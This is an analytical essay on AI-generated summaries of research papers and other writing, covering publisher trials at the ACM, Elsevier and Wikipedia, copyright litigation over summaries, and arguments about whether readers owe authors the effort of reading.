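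The ACM soon made the authors' abstracts the default again. It now labels the summaries as AI-generated and shows when the model wrote them. It said the summaries used less technical language than abstracts and were meant to help readers find papers and decide which to read in full. That purpose is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the summary had to replace the abstract, which helps specialists make the same decision. The ACM said many users had found the summaries useful. It acknowledged concerns about accuracy and duplication, and responded by adding disclaimers, giving readers a way to report problems and changing how it produced the summaries.

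The ACM told users that "we conduct regular audits for hallucinations and other errors". Its notice gave no error rate, so it doesn't show whether the authors had found typical summaries or unusually bad ones. The question became more important as the project grew. In March 2026, SciSummary announced that it had become the library's default provider and was processing more than 300,000 papers (Heckel (2026), in *SciSummary Partners with ACM to Bring AI Summarization to 300,000+ Research Papers*). SciSummary called its summaries accurate, but it was advertising its own product.

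### Three measurements instead of 51

The academic publisher Elsevier ran a trial in which software added questions and answers about a paper below its abstract. In March 2025, Madison Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student, found one of these sections on her first peer-reviewed article as lead author, according to Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025). It wrongly described the study as based on three measurements instead of 51.

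Williams-Hoffman's team had collected 11 samples of seabed near the sites of British atomic tests in Western Australia. They split ten into 50 batches, measured the plutonium in each, and measured the last sample as a control. The software had apparently confused their methods with those of earlier research that the paper cited. Three measurements could not have supported the paper's conclusions, so a specialist who believed the summary would have had good reason to stop reading. Williams-Hoffman said she would "toss" a paper in her field that had analysed only three samples.

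Elsevier had not told her about the section. Getting the number corrected took several weeks and many messages, and Elsevier then deleted the whole section, again without telling her. A colleague of hers found similar mistakes in an AI summary of his paper and complained to the journal, which never replied.

Elsevier's spokeswoman said the trial was short and had human oversight. She added that the company had clearly labelled the answers as AI-generated, linked to the sources and invited readers to rate the answers. But readers can't give a useful rating if they haven't read the part of the paper an answer describes. Williams-Hoffman could have corrected the number immediately, but Elsevier did not ask her.

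### Wikipedia's halted trial

On 2 June 2025 Wikipedia announced a two-week test of AI-written "Simple Article Summaries" on its mobile site, for readers who opted in. *“Yuck”: Wikipedia pauses AI summaries after editor revolt* reports that Wikipedia paused the test almost as soon as it began, after its volunteer editors objected.

The idea for such summaries came out of a 2024 conference, where the editors who discussed it thought the summaries could help people learn. The editors who commented a year later were hostile. Neither group necessarily represents editors in general, since the first chose to attend a discussion about AI and the second chose to protest.

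Wikipedia's editors had more power than most authors because the site depends on their unpaid work. They could not have relied on copyright, since Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to adapt its articles under certain conditions. Chatbots and search engines can still summarise the articles without the editors' consent.

### How far complaints can be trusted

An author's complaint can be very good evidence that a particular summary is wrong. For example, anyone can check Williams-Hoffman's complaint by counting the measurements in the paper. Authors can also explain why an error matters, and only they can report what happened when they asked for a correction.

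Complaints are much weaker evidence of how often summaries are wrong, even when an author reports errors in every summary they checked. Suppose one summary in five contains a serious error, and 1,000 authors each check summaries of three of their papers. About eight of them (1,000 × 0.2³) will find serious errors in all three, while about 512 (1,000 × 0.8³) will find none. The eight have the most reason to post about it. Someone who sees only their posts will conclude that every summary is wrong, although four in five contain no serious error.

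A low number of complaints would be just as hard to interpret, because many authors will never look at the summaries of their papers, and some have died. The ACM could estimate the error rate by choosing a few hundred papers at random and paying their authors to check the summaries. Some authors would refuse, but the ACM would at least know how many. Someone else would also need to compare each reported error with the paper, because authors can mistake a difference in emphasis for a misrepresentation.

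### Two explanations for the backlash

Nelson acknowledged that the evidence for a backlash was anecdotal, and that people rarely post when they feel neutral or mildly positive. But Nelson thought errors alone could not explain how strongly reasonable colleagues were reacting, and suggested two psychological causes.

The uncanny valley is the hypothesis that people like artificial figures more as they become more human, until the figures are almost lifelike and people find them creepy. Nelson proposed that text has a similar effect. Authors don't mind if software translates their papers, extracts citations or suggests keywords, even when it makes mistakes. A summary that competes with the abstract feels different, because writing abstracts is part of a researcher's job. Authors who know that a machine wrote the summary will find fault with the phrasing even if it contains no real errors.

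The experiments on trust give this some support, since people rated identical texts higher when they were labelled as human-written. The fiction writers are a partial counterexample. They knew that models had written the summaries, yet several of them were delighted with the best ones. But those summaries did not replace anything the writers had written. So the ACM's authors may have reacted less to nearly human prose than to the removal of their own abstracts from view. Restoring the abstracts fixed their removal but left the summaries just as uncanny.

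Nelson's other explanation is the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, the novelist Michael Crichton's name for what happens when a reader notices that a newspaper has got a familiar subject wrong, then trusts the same newspaper on a subject they know little about. Similarly, Nelson suggested, researchers hate AI summaries of their own papers but find them useful for exploring other fields. Nelson concluded that the ACM should stop writing summaries that rival the abstract and instead offer several versions of a summary for different audiences, such as schoolchildren and undergraduates.

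The effect is an odd basis for that advice because it describes a mistake. The newspaper is probably no more reliable on the second subject, but the reader can no longer tell. If authors are right that summaries of their papers contain errors, they should expect errors in summaries of other people's papers too. Nelson's proposal makes sense only if many of the authors' objections were quibbles, or if readers from outside a field can tolerate more simplification. Nelson argued the second, and expected summaries for schoolchildren to contain simplifications and perhaps even errors. A schoolchild may not need to know how many batches of sediment someone tested, but would still be misled if the summary got the main result wrong.

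Nelson had the same difficulty with summaries on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. For one paper on proteins, the site offered an 88-word AI summary for general readers and a 107-word one for experts, while the authors' abstract was 219 words. Nelson found the general summary the easiest to follow, but had no background in the subject and was unsure how to judge whether either summary was good.

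An experiment could test whether authors' complaints reflect real errors or hurt pride. Researchers could give the same AI summary to the paper's author and to another specialist who had just read the paper, and tell both that a colleague had written the summary. A third person would check every error they reported. If the author found more real errors, that would show that having written the paper helps in spotting them. If the additional errors the author reported were mostly not errors, Nelson's explanations would look stronger.

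### Author editing and consent

Nelson originally suggested to the board that authors should be able to edit the summaries, much as people edit Wikipedia. This would have spared Williams-Hoffman several weeks of messages. Reviewing the summaries of a short story took at most ten minutes. If checking a paper's summary also takes ten minutes, 300,000 papers would need 50,000 hours in total, but an author with 12 papers would need only two hours.

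Many authors would probably not bother to check summaries of their work, and the ACM has papers going back to 1954 whose authors it cannot reach, so readers would need to know which summaries an author had checked. An author could also delete an accurate sentence about a weakness in the study, or turn the summary into a second abstract full of jargon. A public record of changes, like Wikipedia's, would let readers see such edits. Authors might also approve a fluent draft too quickly, as the junior doctors at NYU Langone seem to have done. They should be less prone to this with their own work, but the fiction writers gave some summaries full marks for faithfulness and then identified errors in them.

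Some authors want the right to refuse a summary, which editing one afterwards does not give them. Nelson saw good arguments for both opt-in and opt-out systems, but neither works for authors who cannot be found. Their papers would go without summaries under an opt-in system, and under an opt-out system they would get summaries that no author had checked.

Permission matters more for unpublished writing. In *Authors Guild adds a new AI clause to their model contract*, Friedman describes reports that some editors and other publishing staff were putting authors' manuscripts into AI tools for summaries without explicit permission. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, responded that nobody in the industry should upload a manuscript to a consumer chatbot without the author's written permission. It also wants publishers to opt out of having the manuscripts used for training, and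 offers authors a contract clause.

The Guild is mainly concerned with privacy and control, so even a perfectly accurate summary would not satisfy it. Subbiah and colleagues showed that asking permission is practical on a small scale. They told the writers which companies would process their stories and what could go wrong, asked those companies not to train on the stories, and paid $50 for each story and its evaluations. A publisher with 300,000 papers would find this much harder, though it could ask authors for permission when they submit new papers.

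### No-derivatives licences

Some of the ACM's authors had published under a no-derivatives licence, which lets people share a work but not distribute altered versions of it. Critics argued that the ACM had broken these licences by publishing AI summaries of the papers.

The argument depends on a summary counting as an altered version of the paper and on the ACM having no separate permission from its authors. The critics established neither. A licence of this kind restricts only what copyright law would otherwise forbid, and copyright protects an author's wording and other creative choices, not facts or ideas. A summary that reports a paper's findings in new words may therefore not count as an altered version. The ACM may also have separate permission, since a publisher usually has its own agreement with authors in addition to the public licence. Authors who want to prevent AI summaries would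 do better to look at that agreement than to rely on the licence.

### Whether a summary can infringe copyright

US courts have not finally decided when an AI summary infringes copyright, but two judges in New York have allowed claims about summaries to go ahead. Both rulings came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether the claim could succeed.

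In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss a group of authors' claim against OpenAI over what ChatGPT writes about their books. He wrote that one of his examples, a ChatGPT summary of George R.R. Martin's novel *A Game of Thrones*, conveyed the feel of the novel "by parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original" (quoted in Publishers Weekly, *Authors class action lawsuit against OpenAI moves forward*). A summary could therefore face a copyright claim even if it copies none of the author's sentences, because a novelist invents the plot and characters as well as the wording.

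Judge Stein found only that a reasonable jury could consider the summary substantially similar to the novel, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI’s motion to dismiss claim* (2025). He did not decide whether the summary was fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. Human summaries can also overgeneralise. *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY*, a briefing by the law firm Saul Ewing, quotes Stein on what a jury could find, but lists among its key points that he found the outputs to be substantially similar.

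Non-fiction authors have a weaker case. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains that Stein had earlier ruled, in the *New York Times*'s lawsuit, that ChatGPT's summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the originals. News articles and scientific papers both consist largely of facts. The researchers who studied the napping nurses could not use copyright to stop someone from reporting that 31 nurses made 18 per cent fewer errors.

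A summary of factual writing can still infringe copyright if it follows the original too closely. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss a claim by 14 publishers, including Condé Nast and the *Guardian*, against the AI company Cohere. The publishers had submitted 75 examples of output from Cohere's model and argued that some of its summaries copied the language and structure of their articles and served as substitutes for them (Mondaq's *Déjà Sue*). Cohere replied that its model put facts into "new and original sentences", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025). McMahon agreed that Cohere could republish the underlying facts, Press Gazette reported, but the publishers' examples were enough for the claim to continue. Cohere has since filed its answer and defences (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's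 *Advanced Local Media v. Cohere*).

The OpenAI case is further along. On 4 September 2026 OpenAI asked Stein to decide the authors' claims without a trial. It argued that ChatGPT's summaries of their books were like those anyone can read for free online and had not damaged the market for the books. It also said that at most seven in ten million ChatGPT conversations had reproduced text from the books (MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026)). That figure covers only copied text, so it doesn't help answer whether a summary in new words can infringe. The comparison with free summaries is more relevant, because judges consider harm to the market when deciding on fair use.

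Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside organisations and individuals on 6 November and had not ruled as of 11 November. The main issue is whether training models on copyrighted work is fair use, so even a clear ruling might not settle the legal status of summaries.

A win for the authors would also do little for those who complain about errors. Copyright infringement depends on how similar a summary is to the original, and a mistake makes it less similar. An accurate retelling of *A Game of Thrones* is therefore riskier for an AI company than a false claim that a study had three measurements. In *AI-generated summaries are a problem*, Wexler describes encountering this with AI-generated knock-offs of her own book. She was less worried about lost sales than about readers who might think she had written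 or approved the knock-offs, or who might misunderstand her argument. Amazon took three weeks to reply to her complaint, and then asked for examples of copied text.

Trademark law comes closer to addressing false attribution. McMahon also let the publishers pursue a claim that Cohere had displayed their trademarks alongside articles its model had made up (Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025)). This could help a well-known newspaper, but few individual researchers or novelists have a trademark to defend.

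## Whether an author is owed a reader's effort

Copyright gives authors some control over copying, but no right to be read. Many writers still feel slighted when a reader has a model summarise their work. The blogger Tracy Durnell, who had removed a blog from Google's search results to keep it out of AI answers, felt "icky and sad" at the thought of people using other models to summarise an essay.

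If readers owe authors some effort, having a model read for them wrongs the author. Even if they owe none, it may leave readers worse off or make writing in general worse. People easily confuse these harms with a wrong to the author, because an argument that summaries make readers shallow sounds like an argument that authors deserve better.

### Reading as an exchange

Some writers describe reading as a deal. In *It's AI, so I Didn't Read*, Alberto describes it as "I give you my thought, you give me your time", and thinks that when one side automates its part, the other rightly feels swindled. Alberto was explaining why readers refuse AI-written text, but the same obligation seems to apply to readers, since someone who reads a two-minute summary of an essay gets the writer's thought but gives much less time in return.

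The computer company Oxide gives a fuller version of this argument in its staff guidelines on language models, which Willison (2025) credits to Bryan Cantrill. Readers normally presume that the writer worked harder on a text than they will have to. If they struggle with a passage, they can assume that the writer understood it, so they should at least try to understand it too. They can't assume this when a model wrote the passage, because the person who signed it may never have understood it or even read it.

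The complaint about summaries can also be reversed, with readers objecting to writers who skip the effort. In *If you can't be bothered writing it*, the historian Hannah Forsyth (2026) finishes the title's sentence with "I can't be bothered reading it". Forsyth already has more journals, newsletters and friends' articles than time to read them, and picks up a new history of capitalism to learn its author's take, not to collect information. Larsson goes further in *The social contract of writing*, arguing that a writer who skips the effort breaks the contract even if the text is correct and well researched.

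None of this shows that readers owe authors effort. Even if a writer who made no effort has no claim on a reader's time, it doesn't follow that a writer who made an effort has one. Forsyth admits to falling behind with friends' work and doesn't suggest that this wrongs them. The idea of a trade is also imprecise, because the writer doesn't receive the hours a reader spends. Writers want to be understood, credited and perhaps paid, and a reader can give them some of that without reading every word.

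The two complaints also differ in whether anyone is deceived. A writer who signs a model's text misleads readers about what they are getting, but someone who privately reads a summary misleads nobody unless they pretend to have read the original. The Boston Globe's *Artificial intelligence and the efficiency trap* describes an Apple advertisement in which an actress arrives at a meeting without having read the pitch and uses an AI summary to pretend she has. Her pretence would have been just as wrong if a human assistant had briefed her.

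Cantrill's guidelines don't extend the contract to all reading either. They say that using models to help with comprehension has "little downside", provided the user protects the document's privacy. They rule out summaries as a substitute for reading only when someone is expected to read the text, as with job candidates' materials. The exchange argument works there because the company asked for the materials and the candidates wrote them for that reader. It also works for peer reviewers, examiners and editors who have agreed to consider a manuscript. Their duty comes from that agreement, so it doesn't extend to everyone who comes across a text.

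### Whether effort makes a work seem better

The exchange argument would have more appeal if a writer's effort were part of what readers value. In the best-known test, *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) told people that a poem had taken either 4 or 18 hours to write, and that a painting had taken either 4 or 26. People thought more highly of the same work when they believed it had taken longer. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* explains that this heuristic, or mental short cut, makes sense because quality is hard to judge and a book that took longer to write and revise is usually better, though an inspired book written quickly is sometimes better than a slow one.

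The finding is least reliable for writing. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues repeated both experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (2023) and replicated the result for paintings but not for the poem. A revised second attempt with the poem gave mixed results. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report an "effort-derogation effect" for everyday creative work such as amateur drawings, where effort counted against the work.

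In a newer experiment, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people each read one of two 200-word fictional stories, both written by Claude. They were told that the author was a human writer, that it was Claude, or nothing about the author. Readers typically guessed that the story had taken 148 minutes to write if they thought a person wrote it and 6 minutes if they thought Claude did. Yet their ratings hardly differed, averaging 4.72 on a seven-point scale with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. These differences could easily be chance, though the experiment was too small to rule out a slight penalty for the AI label.

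Readers who thought a story had taken longer to write enjoyed it more, even when they knew it was by AI. Todasco and Cesare present this as support for the effort heuristic, but people who liked the story may instead have assumed that it took longer. Their own estimates for one story make this explanation more plausible. They estimate that the AI label lowered enjoyment by about 1.0 points by making the story seem quick to write, but raised it by about 1.1 points in some other way. It is hard to see why readers would enjoy a story a whole point more because a machine wrote it.

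People say that effort matters to them. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 70 university students, and 73 per cent said they would pay more for human-made work. Evidence of the process, such as a video or a record of the time spent, had the strongest effect on how authentic and valuable a work seemed, and it also improved opinions of AI-generated work.

People may overrate what they have worked hard to make. In an experiment in *Work More, Then Feel More*, people who had worked harder on an advertising slogan rated it 4.84 on average, while those who had made less effort rated theirs 3.95. Independent judges saw no real difference between the two sets (2.54 and 2.48). An author who worked hard on a text may therefore see value in it that even a careful reader would not find.

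These experiments tested what people think of a work, and none of them involved summaries, so they can't show what readers owe authors. If effort is only a clue to quality, someone who can judge the quality directly doesn't need the clue. Forsyth and Larsson seem to value effort for its own sake. That is a view about what matters in writing, and ratings of stories and paintings can't confirm or refute it.

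### Wording and order

A different objection is that some texts have no adequate summary. In his 1947 chapter *The Heresy of Paraphrase*, the literary critic Cleanth Brooks compared a poem to a ballet or a piece of music. A poem's tensions build and resolve as it goes on, which makes it "an experience rather than any mere statement about experience", and a paraphrase keeps only the statement. Brooks's claim was milder than the title suggests. According to IAI's *The ineffability of meaning*, he accepted that people can usefully paraphrase a poem up to a point, but denied that the paraphrase could replace the poem.

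The objection applies to some prose and drama as well. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang estimated, as a deliberate oversimplification, that a 10,000-word story takes about 10,000 choices. By that estimate, a 100-word summary involves about 100 choices, most of them the model's. *The defensive arrogance of TL;DR* (Seth's Blog, 2024) quotes a summary of *Waiting for Godot* which correctly states that two men wait for someone who never comes. No summary can reproduce the theatre audience's experience of having to wait with them.

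Mule Design's *Summary Judgment* claims more broadly that the value of any work lies in specific quotations, so even a correct paraphrase often misses the point. Its example is a television listing that describes *The Wizard of Oz* as the story of a girl who arrives in a strange land, kills the first person she meets and joins three strangers to kill again. But the listing is a joke that depends on changing the story's framing, and a fairer summary would fix it. The general claim is also too strong. A ward manager loses nothing if someone rewords the finding that 31 nurses made 18 per cent fewer errors, and the researchers would reword it themselves in their abstract. A paraphrase can even improve on the original if the prose is clumsy.

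This objection therefore matters more for some texts than for others. Wording and order account for most of the value of a poem but little of the value of a laboratory report, with speeches and narrative histories somewhere in between.

### What each reader takes away

Durnell objects that a summary assumes everyone wants the same things from a text, when what people take from it depends on what they already know and why they are reading. The linguist Naomi Baron similarly says in American University's *Book-ish* that two people who read the same book will probably reach different conclusions because "they've had different lives". In TidBITS's *Reading Doesn't Fill a Database, It Trains Your Internal LLM* (2026), the writer used to think of reading as importing records into a database, but now compares it to training a model. On that view, a book can change how people think even if they forget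 its contents.

Lyu and Ke found that two researchers' notes on the same paper shared few words, so even specialists seem to pick out different things.

Readers can reply that a summary doesn't have to suit everyone, because they can tell the model what they need. This works when they have a question, such as what a report recommends for small hospitals, but less well for anything they would not have thought to ask about. In *Resist Summary*, Sarris also warns that people who rely on a tool may come to ask only the questions it answers well.

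Open University's *Carry on Reading* reports a more radical version of this argument from the neuroscientist Sophie Scott, who argues that new ideas come from struggling with texts and even from misunderstanding them. If a model clears up the confusion first, the reader can't make a mistake that leads to a new idea. That may be a good reason to read, but authors can't easily use it to defend their own interests, because it values readings they never intended. An author who is angry that a summary got three measurements instead of 51, for example, does not want readers to misread the text creatively.

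### Working through an argument

In *Worse than AI writing is AI reading. What can we do?*, published on Justice Everywhere, the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that students who read an AI summary before class mistakenly think they have understood the author. They may know the author's conclusion and a couple of the reasons for it, but because they haven't worked these out from the text, they don't realise how hard the position is to defend or how tempting the opposite view is. In Gheaus's classes, this has led to vague questions and boredom, even about incendiary topics.

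Gheaus does not oppose AI summaries as such, and grants that models often write much better abstracts than academics do. Gheaus also grants that, with a good prompt, models can reconstruct a slightly unclear argument better than many students can. The objection therefore applies even to good summaries. If Gheaus is right, a clearer summary might teach less because it leaves the student with less to do.

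Psychological research on learning supports part of this. *Against frictionless AI* cites work on "desirable difficulties", which found that struggling to recall and reorganise information gives people a deeper and more lasting understanding of it. Melumad and Yun's experiments on learning from AI syntheses also fit, although participants were not given philosophy papers to read. *The Cliffs Notes paradox* (Seth's Blog, 2023) offers a less rigorous precedent from study guides. In it, a former publisher of a rival to CliffsNotes says the guides were full of insight when people used them as intended, but that having more of them did not lead to more learning.

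Criticising an argument may matter more than extracting it, though. One teacher who commented on Gheaus's post said that students had used AI to write the summary part of their assignments. The teacher dropped the summary and asked for two criticisms and two open questions about each reading. The quality improved a lot, although a quarter or more of the students still did not manage the new task. Someone who starts from a summary and then attacks the argument might learn more than someone who reads every page passively, but no experiment described here has tested this.

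Readers who skip the effort are the ones who lose by it, whether or not they owed it to the author. A student who reads a summary instead of working through a difficult philosophy paper may let down a teacher or waste a course fee, but it is harder to see how this wrongs the philosopher who wrote it, who may have died two centuries ago.

### Writing for machine readers

Delegated reading could also change how people write. Alberto says some people in San Francisco's technology industry already write for an audience of AI agents. Sarris expects AI to put writers who are not concise at a disadvantage, because fewer people will read them in full, and thinks the world will become less detailed as a result.

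A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that polishing a paper takes its author ten hours and saves each person who reads it in full six minutes. With 300 readers, the polishing saves 30 hours, so it is worth doing. If 270 of them switch to summaries, it saves only three hours and is no longer worth doing. The 30 people who still read the paper then get a worse one, although they never delegated their reading. This objection differs from the others because one reader's choice harms other readers.

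Authors may also have less money to support their writing. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, warns in The Boston Globe that news publishers could lose a quarter of their web traffic and $2 billion in advertising if readers settle for Google's summaries.

However, authors have long known that many people read only the abstract, and they still write the rest of the paper, many for reasons that don't depend on the number of readers. Forsyth describes writing as a way of thinking and finding things out, so a careless writer loses as well. A few demanding readers, such as peer reviewers, can also keep standards up. Larsson expects original human writing to become more valuable as generated text spreads. None of these writers measures the decline in care, so it is a reasonable prediction with little evidence so far.

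### The case for delegated reading

People relied on summaries long before language models. A contributor to TidBITS Talk's *When Are Summaries Valuable?* notes that Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* was a summary of a much longer work in progress. Sarris warns about summaries but observes that most of what people read is summary, including news and popular non-fiction, and that a good one shows readers hundreds of things they might explore. If reading a digest or a book review doesn't wrong the author, reading an equally accurate AI summary shouldn't either.

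The one real difference between a review and an AI summary is that a reviewer has normally read the book, so the author has had at least one attentive reader, and the review's readers get that person's judgement. A text summarised by AI may have had no human reader. Authors can reasonably mind this. But a book that no newspaper reviews gets no attentive reader from the newspapers either, and nobody thinks the newspapers have wronged its author.

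A general duty to read would also be impossible to fulfil. At an hour per paper, one person working full-time would need 150 years to read the 300,000 papers that the ACM's supplier was summarising. It is more plausible that people should read an author's argument properly before they teach it or attack it in public. People who merely use a result don't seem to have the same duty. Doctors follow treatment guidelines without reading every trial behind them, and the researchers who ran those trials presumably want them to.

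Because reading time is limited, summaries can also help authors reach the right readers. A policy adviser might receive 30 reports a week, each taking two hours to read, and have ten hours for reading. Without summaries, the adviser can read five, chosen by title or reputation. Reading a five-minute summary of each report takes two and a half hours and leaves time to read three in full. Two fewer authors get a full reading, but the adviser considers all 30 reports on their content, which is better for an unknown author whose report has a dull title.

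Fearn, a teacher and researcher who wrote the Open University post, similarly argues for using AI as a filter, since academics have always skimmed. In the adviser's case, authors benefit only if the adviser goes on to read the three reports. Longreads quotes a *New Yorker* essay predicting that people may routinely start with an altered or shortened text and decide later whether to look for the original. Pew's browsing data give reason to doubt that many will look for it, since people almost never clicked the links in Google's AI summaries.

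Summaries can also make writing accessible to more readers. In the University of Chicago's *Reading in the Age of AI*, Baron suggests using AI to simplify texts for children and non-native speakers, and to give readers an overview before they start on dense technical material. Although Baron's book on the subject is mostly a warning, Baron calls using AI for some reading tasks, some of the time, "a principled choice" (Baron (2026), in *Negotiating How Much AI Reads for Us*).

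Many users of summaries would otherwise have read nothing. In a survey that Baron ran with Anne Mangen, 49 per cent of US university teachers were assigning less reading than in the past, and 34 per cent said this was because students ignored the reading. Another teacher who replied to Gheaus suspected that some students weren't reading the AI summaries either, but suggested that summaries might bring in a few who would never have opened the text. Gheaus answered that it would be better if students read nothing, because a summary informs them but takes away their curiosity, and added that this might be wrong. A teacher could test this by giving half a class a summary and the other half nothing, then counting how many in each half open the paper.

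### Supposing a perfect summary

Suppose a summary is perfect, so that any remaining objection is to delegated reading itself rather than to errors. The summary is faithful to the original, keeps its strength and tone, and includes the most important points that fit its length.

Serazio came close to running this test. For the Boston Globe article, he loaded 100,000 words from his last book into Google's NotebookLM and asked about its themes. He found the answers "flawless", but still thought that people who relied on such tools would lose something by not reading. He already knew the answers to his questions, so the test is little guide to what a stranger would learn. His reaction does show that an author can accept that a summary is accurate and still object to people relying on it instead of reading.

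Perfect summaries would remove complaints about misrepresentation, including most of those that authors made to the ACM and Elsevier, but would not satisfy authors who wanted the publisher to ask them first.

Almost any author would prefer readers to use a perfect summary rather than a poor one, which suggests that authors care more about being understood than about how long readers spend. This is a problem for the exchange argument, which treats taking a writer's thought without giving the time as a kind of cheating. By that reasoning, a reader who uses a perfect summary cheats the writer more, because they get more of the thought in the same two minutes. The argument still holds where the reader has promised to read. A peer reviewer who relied on a summary would have broken the agreement even if the summary was perfect and the verdict was right.

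Even a perfect summary of a poem would not answer Brooks's objection, because it would still be a paraphrase. A perfect summary would only partly answer Durnell's objection. If it were perfect for a particular reader, it would include everything that reader had thought to ask for, and perhaps some things they hadn't, but it could not include an idea that would have occurred to them only when they reached page 90.

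Gheaus's objection also holds for perfect summaries, and might become stronger, since a perfect summary would leave students none of the work they learn from. The worry about careless writing would certainly become stronger. People who know that summaries contain errors have a reason to open the original. Without that reason, more of the 300 readers in the earlier calculation would switch to summaries.

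The reasons that remain after the test mostly concern what readers miss and what may happen to writing. They are good reasons to read, but they don't give authors a general claim on anyone's effort. An author can be sad to lose a reader even if the reader did nothing wrong.

### Five kinds of text

How much is lost depends on the text and on whether someone uses the summary to decide what to read or reads it instead of the text.

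A summary that helps someone choose a novel works like the blurb on the back cover, and its worst fault is giving away the ending. A summary read instead of the novel lacks almost everything people read novels for. In *Reader Bot* (2026), Baron says that an AI summary of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* can feel like "working through the earnings report for a Fortune 500 company", a line quoted in the Publishers Weekly review. Such a summary may still satisfy someone who only wants to follow a conversation about the plot. Baron also recommends using a model to support reading, by having it list the characters in *Anna Karenina* for someone who is partway through.

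A summary is a good way to choose between philosophy papers, especially if models write better abstracts than philosophers, but even a perfectly faithful one is a bad way to judge a paper. Suppose an argument has eight independent steps, and a careful reader would think each 90 per cent likely to be right. The probability that all eight are right is then only 43 per cent (0.9⁸). A summary that gives only the conclusion and the two main steps would leave the same reader 81 per cent confident (0.9²), even if every sentence in it were true. A historian can rely on the summary to learn which side a philosopher took, but a critic cannot rely on it to refute the paper.

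Policy reports lose the least from being summarised. Their authors usually provide an executive summary because they expect busy people to read nothing else. Oxide calls writing that exists to get a job done "operational", and says its readers expect it to be correct and don't much care who wrote it. A perfect summary could therefore replace most policy reports for most readers. Real summaries are riskier. Lee and colleagues found that summarising company filings changed the conclusions of the models that used the summaries to make decisions. But if a hospital manager changes the night rota because of a faulty summary, the nurses have the strongest complaint, because the manager owed it to them to check, regardless of what the report's authors were owed.

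A friend would probably be hurt to learn that you had used a model's summary to decide whether to read their personal letter, though choosing which reports to read this way is sensible. The exchange argument is most convincing here, because the friend wrote to one person and wanted that person's attention. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, people tended to choose human replies even though they thought the AI replies had taken more effort. Who gives the attention seems to matter, as well as how much effort they make.

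Using a model on a letter can also show care. The people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) had all asked AI for advice on personal messages. A few thought it insincere when others did this, and one called it "perfunctory", but most saw it as a sign of effort. One almost cried when she discovered that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her. The interviews were about writing to other people, but the same could be true of reading. Someone who asks a model to explain a difficult letter in a second language, and then rereads the letter, has given it more attention than someone who skims it once.

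If a model wrote the text, there may be no author's effort to respect, and summarising it seems fair. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers who learned that AI had helped with a text made 103 comments about the writer's lack of effort or agency, 77 of them about texts where AI's share was at least half. But a person may still have had something to say. One reader of Forsyth's essay asked why it matters how a text came about if someone meant to communicate through it. If a colleague uses a model to turn a 100-word prompt into four pages, and a second model turns them back into 100 words, sending the prompt would have saved everyone trouble. In *Keep them short*, Brandur similarly asks people who generate text with a model to at least keep it brief.

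It is hard to know which texts these are. At the end of the essay on refusing to read AI writing, Alberto tells readers that the essay was written with AI, to a degree they would rather not know. Some of them had presumably believed that a person wrote all of it. Readers can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who summarises or skips everything that sounds machine-written will sometimes dismiss work that an author spent months on.
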